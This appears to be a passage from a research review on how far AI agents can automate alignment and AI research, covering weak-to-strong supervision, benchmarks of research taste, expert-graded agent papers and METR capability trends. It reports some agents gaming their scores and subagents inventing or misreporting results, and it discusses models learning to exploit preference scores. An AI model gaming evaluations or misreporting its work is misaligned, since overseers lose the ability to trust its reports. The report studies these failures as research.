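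The test at production scale was less successful. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, and the gain of half a point was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates where the weak model is likely to be wrong and corrects those labels using the strong model's own predictions. At production scale, those predictions were too weak a signal to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the predictions was too simple. They tried only this one method, so the result doesn't show that the agents' other methods would fail, but none has yet passed such a test.

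People made the search possible by picking a problem that Anthropic calls "unusually well-suited to automation", building the datasets, defining the score and looking for cheating. Calculating that score, PGR, requires correct labels, which people won't always have when they supervise a system more capable than themselves. PGR is close to an exact evaluator for the small experiment, but only a proxy for the problem that the experiment represents.

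### Training away known failures

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered a wider range of alignment work. It set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was given about 30 minutes of training on one chip and then tested on three to five safety benchmarks. The score multiplied the benchmark results together before averaging, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

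For all ten failures, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in most cases, to automated audits. Searches that used only one benchmark did not produce transferable gains. Evaluator quality therefore mattered here, although the benefit came from a greater variety of proxies rather than an exact measure.

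The comparison with humans is again rough. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving an agent a human idea as its starting point made no clear difference.

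*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) also reports a test close to production. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought that version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is a stronger sign of practical use than the earlier trial on Claude Sonnet 4. However, the same audit guided the search and measured the result, so the score may overstate the improvement. The checks for side effects in the small models were also coarse. Instruction following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed because such a drop could have been chance.

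### Judging research proposals

These experiments began after someone had decided what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can help with that decision. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, working from questions based on real projects. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

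Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model, at 60%, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, based on how often other readers' scores favored the same proposal. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Models tended to favor proposals that answered the original question closely, although the instructions told them not to. When the question was removed, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

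The 77% figure applies only to pairs on which somebody had a clear opinion. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about an experiment's results, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

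High agreement would show that a model could replace some of the feedback that researchers give one another, but not that it can recognize good research, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. If the experts share a mistaken belief, a model that copies it scores well and a better judge loses points. Even without shared mistakes, the labels contain errors. If each pair has a right answer and the experts are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement between them implies that each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would also score only about 87%.

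The small number of pairs adds uncertainty, because getting 60% of 92 pairs right is only about nine more correct answers than guessing would give. A reader of *TASTE* also pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models could not search the web. The benchmark therefore tests quick judgments, while a research group choosing a project might spend days reading and running small trials.

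### Where the forecast applies

The two lines of work fit the forecast if it applies to individual tasks within alignment research rather than the whole field. Agents did very well where a score could guide them, and models did poorly where they had to match expert judgment. Model age doesn't explain the difference, since Fable 5 is newer than the Opus 4.6 agents that succeeded on the weak-to-strong problem. But those agents also had 800 hours to try ideas and learn from failures, while a model taking TASTE had to choose between two texts without running anything.

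A score may also reduce the need for research taste. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many different ideas could make up for poor judgment about which will work, and the follow-up's finding that human starting ideas didn't help is consistent with this. An agent can try many bad ideas if it has a score to rule them out. Without a score, it has to judge which results to believe, and this gets harder as the number of experiments grows.

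| Part of alignment research | How people judge the result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure | Benchmarks and automated audits | Agents beat untested human ideas |
| Weak-to-strong supervision of small models | PGR | 0.97 for agents, 0.23 for two researchers |
| Choosing between proposals | Expert opinion | 60% for the best model, 77% for experts |
| Turning a vague worry into a testable question | Expert opinion | No good benchmark |
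| Combining evidence into a safety assessment | Expert opinion, with no safe final test | No comparable experiment |

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicted a similar order in March. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within six to twelve months, but expected little automation of strategic judgment within 18 months. Humans would also still do most of the work of making vague concerns precise, with AI perhaps doubling the pace. Easy verification is only one of five task features behind this prediction, along with a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data and a narrow range of subjects. The experiments so far can't separate the effects of these features, because the weak-to-strong problem has most of them and strategic judgment has few.

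Automation could shift effort toward the alignment problems that have benchmarks. In the August follow-up, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150. At that price, a company can make a lot of visible progress on problems with benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Published safety scores could then improve quickly while the least understood risks receive little attention.

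Handing well-specified problems to agents could instead give people more time for vague and risky ones, as Wen and colleagues want. Africa recommends that funders stop paying for routine implementation and support researchers who are good at choosing directions. Neither gives data on how researchers have spent their time since agents took over more of the work. How they spend it will depend partly on whether employers reward work that produces no score.

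People could also spend the time they save on building new evaluators. Anthropic expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main constraint on alignment research, and hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will help train models to judge fuzzier work. Such models would let automated search cover more of the field. But Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually write the metrics too, and a flaw in a metric would then affect all the research that optimizes it.

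## Expert-graded tests of open-ended research

In the alignment experiments where agents did best, people had already chosen a problem and decided how to score solutions. Most research projects begin with only a question, and the researcher has to work out what evidence would answer it. In mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions of this kind, using a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Because the paper isn't public, the agent can't look up its findings. The graders have also spent months on the same question.

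### Two unpublished papers

The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper, led by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines how far one can measure a language model's personality traits and control them by changing its weights. The TabPFN paper, from the University of Toronto, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differ from the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that works without the right answers for the new data and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly. The agent also had to explain why its method suited this kind of model in particular.

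Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for chip time, and full web access. It could hand work to subagents and check its remaining time and money at any time. It could get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. People intervened to fix a bug in the agent software, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable final draft.

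The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand how the agents would do, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

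The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving the Personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The TabPFN agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. The alarm beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data, but on real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

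The Personas agent did somewhat better. It received 3 out of 4 for originality, and one of its results interested the authors. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations, but the agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

### How the agents failed

The agents' logs revealed five recurring failures:

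1. *Poor judgment of the standard.* The agents tested their ideas on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
2. *Uncreative responses to criticism.* When a review exposed a serious flaw, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiment.
3. *Little backtracking.* The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never started again with a new one.
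4. *Poor use of resources.* The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.
5. *Instruction drift.* The agents gradually stopped following their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding-agent program, to find out whether the agent software had caused the failures. Nearly all of them recurred. This agent also misjudged its resources, but in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little money left to test its chosen solution properly or write the paper. It did make one clear improvement, which was to find and use a dataset with a real change in it, while the earlier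 agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

Better models may reduce these failures. In trial runs with reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 produced papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the authors. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Feedback the agents did not use

The agents did have an evaluator of sorts in the reviewing subagent, which read their drafts over some fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In its final review of the TabPFN paper, for example, it pointed out that nothing had been proved impossible just because six hand-designed measures had failed. But it listed serious and minor problems together, and the agents treated them as equally important. Both agents also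 gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as rewards in training, which would make open-ended research more like the tasks that already have evaluators. The evidence for their suggestion is weak, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Asking the same AI reviewers to grade the human-written originals would have been a simple test.

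Even an accurate verdict may be poor guidance. If a draft gets "weak reject" in round after round, the agent can't tell from the verdicts alone which revisions improved it. The written comments contained much more information, but the agents made little use of it, so adding a competent judge might not have been enough to improve their drafts.

The agents gamed their evaluators far less than those in the weak-to-strong experiment did. They started with attractive positive claims and dropped them when the results were negative. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Two papers are too few to show that agents game judges less than automatic scores, but these papers were not weak because of attempts to fool reviewers.

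### How much two papers can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better. At that success rate, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time. Even agents that succeeded 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The logs and the reviewers' reasons are more informative than the number of rejections, because they show the same mistakes in separate runs.

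The grading could also be biased. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to each question. They also coauthored the study by Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are well below the borderline, and the AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, didn't recommend the final drafts either.

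The experiment had no human comparison group working under the same limits. The original authors took months and used far more chip time, so it is unclear what a skilled researcher new to the question could have done in six days. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged them to present failed attempts as a negative finding. More time alone would probably not have fixed the papers, since the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning.

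It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that frontier development may consist largely of improving well-defined measures. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes a METR audit that found progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. A company may therefore gain a great deal from AI before agents can write a good paper alone.

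### Why acceptance by a conference is weak evidence

AI-written papers have done better in blind peer review. In 2025, AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The same year, Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, which covers language research. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers.

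Peer review is too noisy for one acceptance to show much. NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A reviewer with a few hours for a paper may also miss that its main result is wrong.

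AI makes this noise easier to exploit because another paper costs little to produce. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten such papers has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted and can leave the rejections unreported. The acceptance rate for all submissions, with human contributions disclosed, would be much better evidence. Shadow evaluations avoid the problem by grading every final paper in depth, though their graders are not blind and their samples are tiny.

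### METR's capability update

METR has tested more models on more tasks, including some that only people can grade. It summarizes the results for checkable tasks as a time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November 2026 update on abilities that matter for AI research. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. METR's earlier plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

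The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any particular model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

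The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length. This also means that length can't explain much of the variation in difficulty among short tasks.

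The models did worse on judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar is a minimum standard, since METR might not want to use an evaluation that is merely competent.

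In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR had already started to combine the two types of test in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). The tasks included a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which a program can score, and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

These results support the forecast's claim about levels of ability, since models are further along on tasks that a program can check. They provide less evidence about rates of improvement. Models improved at designing evaluations within a year, but going from below a bar to above it can't be measured in the same units as a doubling in task length. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

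### Missing evaluators or long tasks?

The research questions in the shadow evaluations lacked an exact evaluator, but they were also long, loosely specified and expensive to work on, so the effect of the missing evaluator is hard to isolate. A comparison by OpenAI has the same problem. It found that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Newsroom America notes that METR's tasks are both easier and more verifiable, so either difference could explain the gap.

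Some results on long tasks favor the evaluator explanation, because they show that length alone doesn't stop agents when they can tell whether the work is going well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to verify. On MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, including some that would take people weeks. METR found the same generation of agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment. Kirgis and colleagues had also used an earlier Claude model, with similar agent software, to build and release an iPhone app.

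Models did worse than people at scoring a philosophical argument, even though this takes far less work than writing a research paper and requires no budgeting or memory over several days. In *TASTE*, most models did no better than guessing when choosing between two research proposals, a similarly brief task. These short tasks are self-contained but hard to score, so they test the forecast better than the shadow evaluations do. They are still an imperfect test because people's ratings define the right answer, which may favor human judges.

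The five failures in the shadow evaluations don't all have the same explanation:

| Failure | Better explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of the standard | Missing evaluator | The agents had no reliable way to tell when their evidence was strong enough |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | Unclear | Reviews identified the flaws, but the agents still had to invent a remedy |
| Little backtracking | Partly a missing evaluator | A trusted score can expose a dead end, but repeated rejections should have done so too |
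| Poor use of resources | Task length | The agents could check their time and money exactly |
| Instruction drift | Task length | A program can count pages |

The agents exceeded the page limit, even though checking it takes a second and leaves no room for disagreement. This is the clearest evidence against an explanation based only on evaluator availability. Agents also use their time poorly on tasks with automatic scores. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up.

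An agent may not learn from failure even when it has an evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but their performance didn't improve. This looks much like the weak backtracking in the shadow evaluations, even though a game provides a clear result. In evaluator-guided search, the surrounding program chooses which earlier attempts to build on. A score may help partly because it lets ordinary software make decisions that the model makes badly.

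Cost and training data, the rival predictors, fit the results less well. Cost can't explain why the Opus agents stopped exploring so early, because they still had most of their credits left. The agent running GPT-5.6 Sol did run out of money, but only after spending most of it on early ideas. Training data is a more plausible explanation for the poor backtracking. Models are trained on many finished papers, but these rarely describe the approaches abandoned before the final one.

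A cleaner experiment would keep the question and budget the same and change only the evaluator. The TabPFN question suits this because a program can score part of the answer. Researchers could collect real datasets on which TabPFN's accuracy is known to fall or hold steady, hide some of them, and measure how often an alarm is right. One group of agents would see its score on the visible datasets, and another would work as before. If the scored group built much better alarms, the missing evaluator would explain a large part of the original failure. If the scored agents still stopped early and forgot their instructions, task length would better explain those problems.

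People would have to choose the datasets for this experiment, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were especially bad at choosing data. METR's test of evaluation design measures much the same skill. An agent that can't build a convincing test of its own idea needs people to make the problem scorable, no matter how good it is at the search that follows.

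## Judgment tasks that improved without an exact evaluator

Models have done badly on many judgment tasks, including TASTE and the shadow evaluations, but they are improving at some. They are now better at choosing what to try next in an investigation and can partly predict which experiments will succeed. A general model has also proved open theorems, mostly from one prompt per problem. These cases count against the strongest version of the forecast, in which AI needs an exact evaluator.

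### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested this skill on its own researchers' work. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which they used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

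Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison of models and people. The researcher had chosen poorly at all 129 moments, but the moments were not selected for the model's mistakes. A model as skilled as the researchers would therefore win more than half of the comparisons.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases, so it doesn't favor whatever a Claude model writes. The two results together give a rough estimate of overall performance. If half of a researcher's decisions are strong and the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, the model would win about 42% of all comparisons. It would win half only if researchers chose poorly about two-thirds of the time.

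Hindsight may distort both results. The judge knows where the researcher's step led but has to guess where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody tried it. Almost any alternative looks attractive if the researcher's step led to a detour, while few look attractive if it succeeded.

The comparison between models is more reliable because they were all tested on the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 more wins, with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in between at 55% and 59%. Some of the gain may come from newer models writing suggestions that a Claude judge rates higher but that are no better in practice. Carrying out a sample of the suggestions would show how much of the gain is real.

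### Predicting which idea will work

It is easier to establish whether a research idea works, because someone can run the experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could pick the better of two competing methods from conference papers. The winner was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. Leading models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. The team then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. The trained model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

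On 45 harder pairs about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. Counting only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic raises the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system.

New methods usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, so a model could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy on pairs where the older idea won. The system also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen during training.

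By October 2026, general models could usefully predict the results of machine-learning experiments without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models suggest changes to solutions for eight machine-learning competitions, then trained the changed versions and measured their scores. Before seeing the results, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the suggested changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the size of the score changes (*R*² = 0.49), although it underestimated the large ones. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks, with an *R*² of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

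Predictions this accurate would already save many training runs. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, a model's top-ranked idea delivers √*R*² of the best idea's gain, or 70% for Opus 5.5. This is equivalent to using an evaluator whose error is about as large as the spread in quality in the earlier formula for picking the best of many candidates. Training only the model's top-ranked idea out of 100 would gain about 1.75*s*, compared with 1.54*s* from training ten randomly chosen ideas and keeping the best.

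Savings may be smaller in real research because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of their ideas to make the score worse. Telling those ideas from genuine attempts may be easier than ranking the genuine attempts. Some apparent skill can also have a simple explanation. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked models which of two language-model training runs would end with the lower loss. When the runs differed in something other than the learning rate, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on a basic forecast only for pairs where another simple rule also gave the right answer.

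*TastyBench* tests whether models can predict which ideas will matter to other researchers. It ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. Models read a short description of each idea and choose between pairs, which produces a ranking to compare with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. Gemini did better with the full introduction and methods sections, reaching a correlation of 0.525, but these sections often contain hints about the results.

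Nobody gave people the same test, so the low scores don't show that models have worse taste than people. All 38 papers had at least 20 citations, so the models had to distinguish successful papers from very successful ones. Citations also depend on the authors' fame and computing power.

### Recognizing a bad plan

A model that can pick the better of two ideas may still fail to detect that both are bad. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,099 research plans from ICLR submissions, with the results removed. Models had to judge whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The correct answers came from ICLR reviewers' soundness scores for the papers. Those reviewers had seen the results, so the team also had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results.

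On average, twelve models approved 91.8% of the sound plans and 74.0% of the unsound ones. If 10% of plans are sound, filtering at these rates raises that share only to about 12%. The models also approved 64.8% of the plans that the researchers themselves labeled unsound.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong. Approvals of unsound plans fell to 19.9%, but approvals of sound ones also fell, to 36.2%. *J*, the difference between the two approval rates, barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.16, so the models had become stricter but no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

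Newer models were better at this. With the standard instructions, *J* rose from 0.04 for GPT-4o to 0.39 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even 0.39 is too low for a model to approve expensive experiments on its own.

Each of these studies uses a different standard of truth, and each standard misses something:

| Test | What counts as the right answer | What it can miss |
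|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next-step test | Verdict of a Claude model that knows how the session ended | Where the model's suggestion would have led |
| Wen and colleagues | Published benchmark results | Ideas that failed and never reached a paper |
| Bansal and colleagues | Measured score after training | Effects that appear only at larger scale |
| *TastyBench* | Speed of gaining citations | Good work that few people noticed |
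| Ho and colleagues | Reviewers' scores and researchers' labels | Flaws that the experts overlooked |

All of these tests also start from existing ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) gave models the work that had probably inspired published papers and asked for new ideas. The models' ideas covered a narrower range than the human ones.

### Proofs from a single prompt

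OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) announced a large set of results from an internal model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model received only one prompt for most problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

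AlphaEvolve, by contrast, can search only with scores from an evaluator written for the problem. A half-finished proof has no such score. The model could still check its own steps as it worked, but it didn't need an outside program to measure its progress.

Computer checking can come after a proof is found. About 45% of the October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the order of work for an earlier set of results. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof checker therefore tested the finished arguments but did not guide the search for them.

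Exact checking still matters for these tasks. OpenAI warned that its October results without a formal proof might contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). People can also take a while to find a mistake. In February, OpenAI submitted attempts at ten problems from the First Proof challenge. As it explains in *first proof submissions*, it initially thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

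The October results are strong evidence that a model doesn't need an evaluator for the specific problem it is working on. They don't show that it could have learned to write such proofs without training on problems that can be checked automatically. Developers routinely train reasoning models on mathematics problems of this kind, and that training probably contributed to these proofs. Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case, because experts generally agree on whether a finished proof is correct but agree much less on whether a research direction is promising.

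### Four substitutes for an exact evaluator

If no program can score a task exactly, developers can still train models on it using a less reliable signal, or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over.

One common signal comes from a preference model. People compare pairs of answers, and the preference model learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits their choices. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

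1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

When answer A leads by one point, people choose it 73% of the time, and when it leads by two points, they choose it 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning can then reward a model for writing answers with high scores. Even poor labels can produce a good preference model. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents did this with labels from a much weaker model.

A model trained against such scores can learn to get high ratings from the preference model without producing what people prefer. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improving systems cites earlier research in which true quality rose at first and then fell as the optimization continued. In research, an idea can sound important and still fail. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trained a model to propose ideas that other models rate highly, but did not test the ideas in experiments.

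Rubrics break a judgment into smaller questions. For a research plan, the criteria might be whether it includes a fair baseline, uses separate test data and states what result would disprove the hypothesis. A judge marks each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. In the post-training experiments, the best agent beat the developer's official model on some targets, including health advice scored this way, where it led by about five points.

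A rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and adding up the scores can hide a fatal flaw. A plan that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.9, even if the one it fails is that the test data must not appear in the training data. The judge can also be too lenient or too strict, as the models in *SoundnessBench* were.

Later outcomes can serve as labels. Developers wait until they know how a decision turned out, then train a model to predict the outcome from information available beforehand. Wen and colleagues did this with papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. An answer counted as right only if the model chose the winner in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25%. After training, an eight-billion-parameter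 model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

The model was trained on language-processing research, and much of its advantage disappeared in other fields, where it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Rewarding correct predictions also did not guarantee good reasons for them. When Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning, one version stopped writing any reasoning. Another sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

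Public records are a limited source of labels because they leave out most failures, but AI companies have their own records of experiments that didn't work. Bansal and colleagues cite research by Wang and colleagues in which records of past experiments improved models' predictions, so this method may work better inside companies than the public studies suggest. The delay in getting labels is harder to avoid. A small training run provides a label within hours, but it may take years to learn whether a research program was worth starting.

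Finally, skills learned on checkable tasks, such as reasoning at length, may transfer to judgment tasks. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised Opus 5.5's *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49 and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.28 to 0.38. More reasoning also helped Claude Fable 5 on TASTE, although the model still scored well below the level Baig and colleagues estimate for experienced researchers.

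This is indirect evidence of transfer, since these models also had many other kinds of training. A direct test would be to train only one of two identical models further on checkable problems, then compare their research judgment. Transfer is also unreliable. In the same study, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 gained almost nothing from more reasoning, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were good at coding but often misjudged what their experiments had shown.

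### Whether these cases refute the forecast

AI does not always need an exact evaluator while it works on a task. The October proofs are the clearest example. The prediction studies also support this, because Opus 5.5 made useful forecasts before anyone ran the experiments.

The weaker claim that exact evaluators are necessary somewhere in training is harder to reject. The labels used by Wen and by Mule came from benchmarks, most of which a program can score, so the models learned judgment from results that evaluators had already produced. Preference models and many rubrics are better counterexamples because their signal comes from human opinion. However, models trained with them have usually also been trained on tasks with checkable answers, and none of these studies separates the effects of the two kinds of training.

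The forecast ordering also holds, because AI can improve at judgment tasks while their automation still lags behind that of kernels and compilers. Mythos Preview's 64% comes from moments chosen because humans had made errors, and Opus 5.5 still gets the direction wrong for almost one idea in five. Neither result shows AI choosing a research program without human steering.

These cases show that the forecast should depend less on whether an exact evaluator exists today than on how soon and how reliably someone can find out whether a judgment was right. Researchers can learn within hours whether a change helps a small model, but they may need months to establish whether a new method beats published ones. Nobody can safely test whether an oversight method would restrain a system far more capable than people. On this measure, choosing capabilities experiments is likely to be automated before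 judging whether an advanced system is safe, even though neither task has an exact evaluator.

This version would also be wrong if models caught up with experts as quickly on judgments that never receive an outcome label as on those that receive one within hours. Evaluator availability would then predict little about research judgment, however broadly one defines an evaluator.

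## Interviews, usage records and outside audits at AI companies

Records from AI companies show which tasks researchers give to AI in their daily work, where the tasks aren't chosen to suit an experiment. They also show how well researchers predicted this two years earlier, when coding assistants could do much less.

### What researchers expected in 2024

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how AI might automate their work. All eight expected engineering tasks, such as writing and debugging code, to be the main source of automation over the next five years. Two also thought generating or curating training data was a promising target.

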